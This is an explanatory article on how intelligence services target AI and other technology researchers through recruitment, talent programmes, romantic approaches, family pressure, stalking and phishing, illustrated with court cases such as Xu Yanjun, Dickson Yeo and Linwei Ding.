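# Espionage against researchers in AI and other sensitive technologies, and the defences against it

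## Why intelligence services target researchers

Espionage against researchers is the covert collection of scientific and technical knowledge from the people who hold it. Intelligence services, such as China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, are state bodies that collect secret information. They may break into a scientist's email, follow an engineer home, pose as an employer or pay a laboratory employee to copy files. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. Some organisations, including the MSS, both collect secrets abroad and hunt spies at home.

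An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, including cleaners and contractors as well as senior scientists. Insider risk is the chance that such a person harms the organisation, by mistake or on purpose, whether for a foreign state or for private reasons. The motive is often hard for the employer to tell, because an engineer who takes source code to a new job can leave the same traces on its computers as one who takes it to a foreign intelligence officer.

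Spies pursued physicists, aircraft engineers and chip designers for decades before they took an interest in AI companies. That interest is now growing, according to an Indian news agency's summary of a December 2026 New York Times investigation (IANS, *US AI firms face growing spy threat*, 2026). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). US officials in late 2026 often write "super intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write "AI". For example, the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced in November, deals with the misuse of advanced AI in general.

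### What an AI company has that is worth stealing

The most obvious thing to steal is a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. They can also retrain the model to remove the refusals the company built in.

Training methods are less tangible than model weights. They include how a company chooses and cleans its data, the order of the training stages, the settings that keep a long run from failing, and the record of what the company tried and gave up. Stealing these methods gives a thief a head start on building the next model, whereas stealing the weights provides the current one.

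Intelligence services also want the designs of chips and data centres, which determine how much computing a company gets for its money. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took material of this sort, more than 2,000 confidential pages on Google's AI infrastructure, according to the Justice Department. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

Competitors and governments are both interested in a company's business plans, such as release dates, prices and chip orders. They are also interested in its dealings with its own government, such as which agencies use its models and what rules officials are considering. A recent hacking campaign suggests that someone wants information about these dealings. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes how a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as officials and as an Anthropic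 employee in emails to American AI policy experts. The group wanted access to the cloud accounts of people at think tanks, at universities and in the legal sector, few of whom would have had model weights to steal.

A developer can copy some of a model's ability without stealing any files by training a new model on the existing one's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, linked to China. But distillation doesn't reveal the methods used to produce the original model, and a rival needs documents or people to get those.

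### Why a person can be worth more than a file

Skilled technical work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None had succeeded from published papers alone, and every team that got one working had been in touch with people who had already built one. The papers were accurate but left out details that their authors did not know were important.

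Stolen files do not by themselves give a rival a working project. A folder may hold thousands of pages, many of them out of date, and a former employee can tell which ones the company still relies on, while an outsider cannot. The former employee also remembers which experiments failed, which matters a great deal in a field where a large training run is very expensive, and can help adapt a method to different chips when the written instructions stop working. An insider who stays in the job can also report on new work and identify colleagues who know what the insider does not.

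ClearanceJobs' *Why Your Hiring Process May Be Your Greatest Security Risk* (2026), a trade-press article for people with security clearances, similarly argues that people in defence work have know-how and access that are hard to get by hacking alone. It adds that even a rejected applicant may learn something useful from the interview.

Model weights are the main exception. A thief can run a model without understanding how it was made, so the target is the file itself, and an employee is only one way to get it. But stolen weights lose value as newer models come out.

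### Klaus Fuchs and the Farewell documents

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, volunteered to help Soviet intelligence in 1941, while he was working on the British atomic bomb project. He moved to the United States at the end of 1943 and reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in August 1944. There he worked on the theory of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a nuclear explosion. During 1945 he gave a courier, Harry Gold, written descriptions of the plutonium bomb.

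Fuchs had done some of the calculations himself, so he could pick out what mattered and explain it. After the war, when he was back in England, his Soviet contact brought him technical questions. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Its physicists still had to check what they received, and its industry still had to find uranium and make plutonium. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables that pointed to him, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

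The Farewell documents show how the Soviet Union decided which foreign technology to collect. Farewell was the French security service's code name for Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T, the KGB's science and technology branch. In 1981 and 1982 Vetrov gave the French some 4,000 secret documents, which France shared with the United States. According to the documents, Soviet defence ministries listed the technology they wanted, a central commission approved the requests, and intelligence officers abroad tried to fill them. The ministries later reported how much the material had helped. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

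Under a system like that, a researcher who works on something on a ministry's list can attract a spy without being famous or senior. The two cases also rest on firmer evidence than most recent ones, because one spy confessed and the other brought out his own service's records. In the AI industry, much of the public evidence consists of claims by prosecutors, officials and companies that courts have not yet tested.

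### Three kinds of watching

A researcher in a sensitive field may interest a foreign intelligence service, the researcher's own government and an employer at the same time. These three have different purposes and powers, but news reports often do not distinguish between them.

Foreign intelligence services target researchers for their knowledge or access, and usually hide who they are. American officials accuse China of this most often. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a guide from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, warns that China tries to recruit American experts in AI, semiconductors and other fields. Chinese officials describe similar attempts to recruit Chinese researchers. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) publicised the case of a researcher, surnamed Zhang, who had worked on a classified project as a doctoral student and then gone abroad.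 According to *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a foreigner who claimed to work for an investment consultancy bought Zhang dinners and gifts, praised his talent and hired him as a paid adviser. The foreigner introduced an associate after learning that Zhang would join a defence institute back in China. Zhang eventually reported the approach, and the authorities did not prosecute him. The MSS's account is the only one, and the ministry has an interest in publicising cases where people who come forward are spared. Still, the approach resembles the way American officials say Chinese officers recruit.

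A government watches its own researchers to keep them from leaking, defecting or falling for such an approach. It may also use its power over them to have them collect information from others. ODNI (2026) warns that China and Iran may require, pay or pressure citizens who study or work abroad to report on their research or to identify important American colleagues. ODNI calls people who gather information through an academic or business post "non-traditional collectors". Some do so without knowing it, and some are US citizens. The warning concerns what a state may do and is not evidence against any particular student. ODNI also acknowledges the valuable contributions of researchers who come to the United States.

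Employers watch their staff to protect the company, and may be looking for risks unrelated to any foreign state. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building. Employers can monitor much of the activity on their own computers, but very little of what happens elsewhere, such as at a conference hotel.

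### Who is targeting AI companies

The Times investigation, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. The public evidence is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

The public evidence of state involvement is strongest for China, because of the Ding verdict. The jury convicted Ding of trade secret theft and of economic espionage, a US crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The verdict does not by itself show that an intelligence officer recruited or directed Ding, because the crime does not require it. Public knowledge of the wider campaign depends on official warnings, security firms such as Proofpoint, and analysts. *From Outside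 Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a think-tank report, argues that China coordinates spies, hackers and nominally private firms, and that insiders remain the most damaging channel. China's Foreign Ministry rejects the best-known recent allegation, that a woman alleged to have had an affair with the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia is a Chinese intelligence asset.

The evidence that Russia targets researchers rests mainly on one set of charges. On November 18, 2026, US prosecutors accused Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of stalking employees of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to armed forces. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), an opinion article that calls for a tougher American response, recounts the allegations. The FBI says that the Russian government recruited, directed and paid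 D'iu, and that its own agents found a notebook with ten addresses of employees and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. If prosecutors prove this, it will be clear evidence of Russian interest in individual staff, though at a defence contractor and not at one of the laboratories that train the leading models.

There is very little public evidence about the Gulf states. A former OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia is charged with secretly recording conversations in an executive meeting room and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with working for any government, and the engineer's nationality is not evidence of doing so. The only other public evidence is the Times' interviews.

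Commercial rivals have an obvious motive, and every company that loses staff to a competitor loses some knowledge with them, mostly legally. In a filing before its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic warned investors that competitors, as well as state-backed actors, might put pressure on its employees. Companies list possible harms in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone has tried this. Anthropic also wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it, which is a firmer claim because it concerns the past.

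### How many attempts there are

The most widely quoted figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that supervises contractors and universities cleared to handle classified information. Its latest annual report, published in September 2026, covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents that year in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, IANS reported, up from more than 2,700 in the previous edition. Over the same period, the number of suspicious-contact reports, which cleared organisations submit when something looks wrong, fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. These figures cover AI companies only to the extent that they do cleared work.

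Reports fell by almost a third while identified incidents rose slightly, so the share of reports that became incidents rose from about one in twelve to about one in eight. Foreign services may have tried harder, contractors may have stopped forwarding junk email, or analysts may have changed what they counted as an incident. The totals alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a contact is counted only if somebody notices it, finds it odd and reports it. A training course can raise the number of reports without any change in spying, and an approach that fools its target is never counted.

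The agency's threshold for counting a case has changed over the years. It counted 6,026 cases for fiscal 2018, but DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* shows that this included any contact with at least "an even chance" of being an attempt to gain unauthorised access or compromise an employee. Comparing that figure with the recent 2,900 would wrongly suggest that spying has halved. Officials also give different figures for recent years. David Cattler, then the agency's director, spoke of 3,000 to 4,000 serious cases among more than 32,000 reports, according to the military news service DVIDS. Another official, in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, put the credible ones at 4,000 or 5,000 out of 30,000.

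Counts of attempts also depend on what is treated as a contact. Job applications were the most common method in fiscal 2021, making up about a third of reported attempts, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site. Many of the applications from the Near East came from students seeking postgraduate research at American centers with sensitive or classified projects. Some applicants may have been working for a government, but their résumés could look the same as those of honest students.

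The agency's capacity also limits the figures. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that in fiscal 2025 the agency carried out fewer than 40% of the contractor facility inspections it was supposed to make, and that its computer system lacked the tools to identify risks and regional trends easily.

Even less data has been published on AI companies. A member of Google's security team told the Times that suspected honey traps, in which a spy feigns romantic interest, had nearly doubled in a year, but this was an estimate given without a count.

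## How an intelligence officer recruits a researcher

Intelligence officers usually recruit in a series of steps called the recruitment cycle. They find someone with useful access, learn about that person, build a relationship, ask for secret help, direct the work and eventually end it. James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, told an American jury in 2021 that all intelligence services use the same process. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld the jury's verdict, quotes him calling the cycle "the bread and butter" of human intelligence. The defendant, Xu Yanjun, was an MSS officer who had tried to recruit an American jet-engine engineer, and the court record of that attempt is unusually full.

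### The six steps and where they fail

Spotting is the search for people who have, or will soon have, access to what the service wants. An officer can do much of it from a desk, because conference programmes, patents, author lists and LinkedIn profiles show who works on what. At this stage the researcher sees at most a connection request from a stranger. But public profiles don't show which files people can open, so officers waste effort on people who have little to give.

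The officer then assesses whether the person might agree, and what might persuade them. Debts, a stalled career, political sympathies and relatives abroad all matter. Some of this is in public records, and some comes from elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information in ordinary conversation without appearing to ask for it. For instance, an officer might say something wrong about how a model was trained and wait for the researcher to correct it. Officers often misjudge people. An engineer who complains about a manager may still be loyal to the company, and one who seems eager may already be talking to its security team.

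Developing the relationship can take months. The officer pays for dinners or travel and asks for small things that are easy to justify, such as a summary of published research, usually for a generous fee. Zhang, the Chinese researcher whose case the MSS publicised, first received dinners and gifts, then a post as a paid adviser. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports warning signs from Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, including a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. O'Neill was talking about executives, but the signs apply equally to engineers. A slow approach gives the target time to become suspicious and tell someone, although O'Neill warns that people who have become emotionally attached may not listen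 to a security officer.

Recruitment happens when the officer asks for secret help and the target agrees, though there may be no single moment of agreement if each request is only slightly more improper than the last. Some officers admit which government they work for. Others pose as consultants or use a "false flag", claiming to represent a country the target likes better. Asking is dangerous for officers because a target who refuses can go to the police, so they like to ask in their own country, where the target's government cannot arrest them.

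The officer then tells the researcher what to collect and how to copy and send it, and gives the researcher deadlines and lists of questions. The officer also pays for the material and checks that it is genuine. Many operations are discovered at this stage, because downloads leave records on the employer's computers, unexplained cash attracts attention, and investigators can read messages stored on phones.

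The relationship ends when the source loses access, becomes unreliable or comes under suspicion, or when the service has what it wanted. The officer may stop calling, or pass the source to a colleague. A source who wants to stop may find that the officer has kept receipts for the payments and can use them as blackmail. Both can still be exposed after contact ends. Fuchs confessed after codebreakers had read cables several years old, and Vetrov gave France his own service's files.

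Some spies volunteer instead of being recruited through this cycle. *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, a 2008 Defense Department report by Katherine Herbig, found that among Americans caught spying, about two-thirds of those who had started since 1990 were volunteers. Fuchs also volunteered. Nobody has to spot or befriend a volunteer, so a company that trains its staff only to recognise suspicious strangers will miss some of the people most likely to harm it.

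### Why people agree

The traditional account of why people spy is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave secrets to the Soviet Union out of ideology. An engineer with gambling debts might do it for money, and one who has had an affair might give in to blackmail. Ego might motivate a researcher who feels passed over and enjoys being treated as an expert.

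MICE works as a checklist, but it doesn't explain well why one person spies and a colleague does not. Plenty of researchers have debts or resent their managers, but very few of them pass on secrets. Motives can also mix and change. A person may start because the attention is flattering, continue for the money and end up too frightened to stop. The list also leaves out friendship and a feeling of obligation, which the officer spends most of the development stage trying to create.

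Randy Burkett of the CIA proposed a replacement in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013). Burkett took six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose work deals mainly with how salespeople and fundraisers get others to say yes. Their initials spell RASCLS:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour, such as a paid trip.
- Authority: they defer to titles and institutions, such as a university's international office.
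- Scarcity: they value an offer more if it will soon expire.
- Commitment and consistency: someone who has agreed to a small request finds it harder to refuse a similar, larger one.
- Liking: they help people who seem friendly or similar to themselves.
- Social proof: they take comfort from hearing that respected colleagues have already accepted.

RASCLS describes the officer's methods, whereas MICE describes the source's motives. RASCLS therefore explains gradual recruitment much better, but it explains volunteers badly, since no officer has influenced them before they make contact. Most of Cialdini's evidence also comes from situations where people risk little by saying yes, and it is unclear how far it applies to a crime like economic espionage, which can bring 15 years in an American prison. The six principles are also not much use for telling a spy from anyone else, since honest recruiters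 flatter people, pay for lunch and mention deadlines too.

### Xu Yanjun and the GE Aviation engineer

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to lecture in China. He often used the name Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of a provincial science association. Before a visit, Xu asked Chinese aviation specialists what they wanted to know. Davis recounts that the specialists then met the visitor, and afterwards judged the value of the information and suggested follow-up questions. As in the Soviet system described in the Farewell documents, but on a smaller scale, engineers set the questions and intelligence officers found someone to answer them.

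The trips also gave the MSS access to the visitors' computers. While the MSS took the visitors to dinner, Xu worked with others to hack or copy the computers left in their hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. An expert who refused to answer any improper questions could therefore still lose confidential files.

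In March 2017 Chen Feng wrote on LinkedIn to David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation in Cincinnati. No other company had managed to copy the engine fan that used these blades. Chen said he ran the international office of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and invited Zheng to give a talk. The university would pay for his travel. Zheng was already planning to visit family in China, so he accepted. He warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five of GE's export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission.

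Zheng gave the talk, met Xu, who used the name Qu Hui, and received $3,500 from Chen for his expenses and the lecture. He understood that the money really came from Xu, who told him he was welcome to come back. Almost everything Zheng had seen so far would also have happened on an ordinary academic visit.

The FBI had noticed the trip. Its agents interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. From then on, the FBI controlled his side of the conversation. In January 2018, Xu asked for information on system specifications and the design process. With GE's help, the FBI sent him two pages that carried a warning about proprietary content. Despite the warning, Xu asked in February for a directory of the files on Zheng's work laptop and explained how to make one.

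Once he had the list, Xu asked Zheng to bring the laptop to a meeting in Europe, along with a portable drive containing copies of the files. He called the earlier material "pretty good stuff". Zheng had told Xu that GE was sending him to Europe and that he couldn't travel to China, which drew Xu out of China, where he was safe. Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive, and investigators also found photographs of Zheng and his family. Soon after the arrest, someone remotely wiped one of the four phones.

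At trial, Xu said he had wanted only publicly available information. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), an earlier version of the same opinion, lists the evidence against this. Xu had used a false name, told Zheng to keep sensitive material off his GE email account and suggested a meeting place where colleagues would not see them. He would not have needed to do any of this to get published research. The defence also objected that Olson had in effect told the jury what Xu intended. The trial judge had instructed jurors to ignore any such testimony, and the appeals court found that instruction sufficient.

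The jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets, and of attempting both crimes against GE. The verdict establishes that an MSS officer used lecture invitations to go after trade secrets. Zheng's unauthorised copying in 2017 was his own doing, but it is unclear how far he would have gone alone, because he was already working with the FBI when he received each of the escalating requests in 2018.

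A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. He served about six and a half, counting from his arrest. *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024) reports that President Biden granted him clemency on November 22, 2024, in an exchange that freed three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. China said that the citizens it got back had been held for "political purposes", according to the Associated Press (2024). The exchange came about four months after the appeals court first upheld the verdict.

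### Ji Chaoqun and the list of names

Ji Chaoqun, who went home in the same exchange, was a Chinese student in Chicago whom Xu had registered as an overseas agent in January 2014. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people in the United States whom the MSS might want to recruit, and Ji obtained and sent back background reports on them. The U.S. Department of Justice also says Ji received training in how to talk to the FBI if agents approached him at his school.

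Ji did not have to steal anything for his first assignment, because anyone can buy a commercial background report. The people on the list had no way of knowing that someone had bought one on them. His crime was acting for a foreign government without telling the American authorities. He joined the US Army in 2016 under a scheme for foreigners with valuable skills, told the MSS that he had got in, and planned to seek citizenship and a top-secret clearance. A jury convicted him in September 2022, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. As in this case, the person who gathers the names may be a student at the start of a career who knows no secrets.

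### Networking sites and sham consultancies

Using a false profile on a networking site is faster than flying lecturers to Nanjing and costs almost nothing, and one officer can write to hundreds of people. The officer often poses as a headhunter or runs a consultancy that exists only as a website. Typically the officer asks for a CV, holds a short video call, commissions a report on something public and pays promptly. The officer then asks for another report, this time with "insight" that isn't available elsewhere, and moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.

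Posing as a consulting firm or recruiter works because legitimate firms pay specialists by the hour to brief investors on their industry, and AI engineers receive many honest messages from recruiters they have never met. A researcher can ask who the final client is and whether the firm minds their employer knowing about the work. An honest firm may decline to name its client, but it has no good reason to want the arrangement hidden from the employer.

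In April 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over the previous five years. In October 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The first figure covers several states and the second only China, so together they do not show that approaches doubled. Both count people approached, and MI5 hasn't said how many of them replied or gave anything away.

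MI5 sometimes names particular accounts. In November 2025 it warned members of the British Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles, in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, which it said were being used to recruit for the MSS. The Chinese embassy called the accusation a fabrication. On June 3, 2026, security agencies issued a joint bulletin about recruitment by Chinese military intelligence, which is separate from the MSS.

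Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, pleaded guilty in Washington in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. According to the facts he admitted, men who claimed to work for Chinese think tanks approached him in 2015, after he gave a talk in Beijing, and offered to pay him for political reports. He came to understand that they were intelligence officers. When one asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese military, he refused, but he kept working for the officers.

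In 2018 Yeo set up a fake consultancy that used the name of a real American firm, and advertised jobs. More than 400 people sent CVs. About nine in ten were US military or government personnel with security clearances, and Yeo sent his handlers the CVs he thought would interest them. He also searched a networking site for targets, and its software kept suggesting more. He said that checking the suggestions felt almost like an addiction. His handlers told him to find out whether people were unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

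Yeo persuaded at least three Americans to write reports, which he told them were for clients in Asia. One was a civilian on the F-35 fighter programme who had confided in him about money troubles. Another was an Army officer at the Pentagon who received at least $2,000. FBI agents stopped Yeo in November 2019, when he flew back to the United States hoping to get classified material from the officer. He was sentenced to 14 months in prison. Because Yeo admitted the facts, the case is stronger evidence than any official warning. But his sources worked for the government, so it does not show how well the method works on engineers at private companies.

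Some targets report the offer. The New York Times (2026) described in May how an aide to the US House committee on China received one from a "Mr. Chen". Chen offered $10,000 or more for phone calls every other week about the committee's work and American policy, and repeatedly promised $2,000 in advance. The aide told his bosses. Chen had skipped most of the development stage, and the amount he offered revealed his purpose.

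### Talent programmes

A talent programme is an official scheme to attract skilled people from abroad. Many governments run them, often to bring home people who have emigrated. China's best-known one, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008, and Chinese provinces and cities run many more. A scientist applies, sometimes at a recruiter's suggestion, and a university or company acts as host. The contract may offer a salary, a housing grant and money for a laboratory. In return, the scientist agrees to spend part of each year in China, publish or file patents there, train students and sometimes recruit others.

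American officials object to some of the contract terms in China's talent programmes. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that certain Thousand Talents contracts gave Chinese institutions rights over the scientist's inventions, or required the scientist to keep the arrangement confidential. Those terms can conflict with what the scientist has already promised a US employer. A talent programme can also help an intelligence service with the first two steps of the cycle, because officials can learn from an application what the applicant knows and that they are willing to work in China. It is not publicly known how often the MSS uses applications this way.

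Joining a talent programme is not in itself espionage. A member might teach, publish openly and tell both employers everything. American prosecutors have often charged members with hiding their membership rather than with espionage. In the most prominent case, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in December 2021 of lying to the government about his Thousand Talents contract and of failing to report income and a bank account. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

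At the trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, prosecutors used his application to a Shanghai talent plan as evidence of what he meant to do with the stolen files. "It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," prosecutor Casey Boome told the court, The Wire China reported. The crime was taking Google's technology. Such an application can help show why someone copied files, but prosecutors need other evidence to prove the copying.

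### Romantic approaches

A honey trap may lead to blackmail, but it can also yield information without it, because an affectionate partner can ask about work every evening, meet colleagues and borrow an unlocked laptop.

The most detailed account involving an AI company comes from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times for its December 2026 investigation. According to IANS, a woman started talking to him at an Equinox gym in New York earlier that year. She said she came from a small California town close to where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported it to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

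The home town would fit Burkett's principle of liking, and an officer could have found it online, but it could also have been a coincidence. The second person supports the engineer's story, but Google's reasons for its conclusion aren't public, and no court has examined them. The claim that suspected incidents nearly doubled in a year also needs caution, because it is one Google security employee's estimate, which the New York Times reported.

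Older stories often rest on even weaker evidence. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* repeats a former intelligence officer's story, first told to the London Times, of a Russian woman who married an American aerospace engineer and secretly gathered intelligence. The officer now advises technology founders on screening foreign investors, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The allegation about Alice Huang and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has had far more publicity, but it is also unproven.

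Courts have dealt with a few cases outside the technology industry. David Slater, a civilian employee of the US Air Force, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to pass on national defence information. Someone who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine had asked him what he saw on the screens at work, and he sent her the information through a foreign dating site, with no need for a meeting.

### Relatives abroad

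Money and friendship do not work on everyone, so some states also use threats. The easiest to make are about family. An official visits the parents of a researcher who lives abroad and mentions their pensions, a brother's job or a passport renewal that might take a long time. The researcher then gets a worried phone call from home. The threat can stay implicit, so even if the FBI were listening, it might not hear anything that sounded like a crime.

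The best court evidence of such pressure comes from a case about a fugitive. In June 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men of taking part in a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The conspirators had flown his elderly father from China to deliver the message. A note later left on his door said his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. Beijing wanted the man, not his knowledge, so the verdicts prove that people working for China will put pressure on a family in the United States, but not that they do so to obtain research.

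Public evidence about researchers is much thinner. Victims have good reason to keep quiet while their relatives are within reach, so the known cases probably understate the problem by an unknown amount. Coercion also has disadvantages for the officer, because a frightened source may hand over as little as possible or go to the police once the family is safe. An employer cannot protect an employee's parents in another country, but it can make threats easy to report and ensure that employees don't lose their jobs for reporting them. If companies treat every employee with family in China as a risk, those who are threatened will be less likely to ask for help.

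### The Palantir stalking case

Igor D'iu, the Russian charged in November 2026, is accused of watching employees, but prosecutors have not said that he tried to recruit any. He is charged with acting as a foreign agent, stalking, conspiracy and document fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes the target only as a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. News organisations have identified it as Palantir from the details.

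D'iu's alleged handlers found him on the messaging app Telegram and got him into the United States through Mexico. According to court filings described in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026), they sent him "target packages" on individual Palantir employees, including one executive. These listed home addresses, relatives, career histories and "strengths and weaknesses". His tasks included photographing laptop screens in cafés near the Palo Alto office and knocking on doors dressed as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby, though it is unclear from the filings whether they collected any. They paid him $15,000 in cash three times.

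The investigation began after D'iu followed a woman from the office for almost 30 miles in September. Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) reports that she tried to lose him on back roads and in a grocery store parking lot, then called emergency services and drove to a police station. D'iu told police he had wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir's security footage showed his rented car outside the office on earlier days, and may also show him trying to follow two other employees.

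An officer assessing potential recruits would want profiles of their weaknesses, so the handlers may have been preparing to recruit someone. Intimidation may also have been an aim in itself, since following a driver for 30 miles is a poor way to win her trust. The local US attorney described an operation to "target and harass" staff because the company helps Ukraine, and D'iu told investigators that his handlers gave the same reason for choosing the company.

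The FBI says the case fits a wider Russian practice of hiring "disposable agents", people with little training whom an intelligence service considers expendable. D'iu searched for the company and for employees' addresses using accounts in his own name, which a trained officer would be unlikely to do. He pleaded not guilty on November 24, and his next hearing is on December 17, according to Life.ru's *Россиянин Дью отверг все предъявленные ему обвинения в американском суде* (2026).

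## Electronic surveillance of researchers

An intelligence service can learn a lot about researchers without an officer meeting them. It can trick its way into an email account, infect a phone, copy a laptop at an airport or order an internet company to hand over messages. A hacker can break into an account from another continent, whereas a hidden recorder, such as the one prosecutors say a former OpenAI engineer used, requires someone in the room. The public evidence about American operations comes largely from published law and leaked documents, unlike the evidence about Chinese operations.

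### The TA419 emails

On July 8, 2026, American experts on AI policy began to receive emails from someone claiming to be Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes them to the China-aligned group TA419. Later emails used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sender invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Otto reports that in February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the US military's use of the company's Claude models. The question was a natural one to ask because the subject was highly controversial at the time.

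In the first email, the attackers asked only for a reply. They then sent anyone who answered a link to a fake Microsoft OneDrive sign-in page. The page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft as the victim typed them, so the login worked and the attackers kept the open session. The successful login gave the victim little reason to suspect anything. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which are login credentials stored on the user's device that work only on the genuine site. It also advises people to check unexpected invitations through a separate channel, such as a phone number they already have.

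Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also realised that the email from "Parker" was fake after asking others in the field. He told Reuters that it had "felt slightly, nebulously off". AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, says that the recent campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint concluded that the group was interested in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology. The same group had been trying to steal passwords at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025.

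Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, internet infrastructure and targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. None of these is conclusive alone, because hackers can copy one another's malware and rent the same servers, and many governments want to know Washington's plans for chip exports. Together they make a Chinese group the most likely explanation, but they do not identify an agency. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not directly link the activity to the Chinese government or say whether the group had got into any accounts. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, goes further and refers to "government-backed" groups. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

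### SugarGh0st and fake recruiters

In an earlier campaign, in May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group emailed fewer than ten people, all connected to one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The group used a free email account and a message about AI to try to install SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. That October, OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group using the same malware had emailed its employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI said its filters had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes.

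Proofpoint found that in July and August 2025 TA415, a China-aligned group, posed as John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, to reach people who work on trade and US-China relations. The group also sent invitations to a closed briefing in the name of the US-China Business Council.

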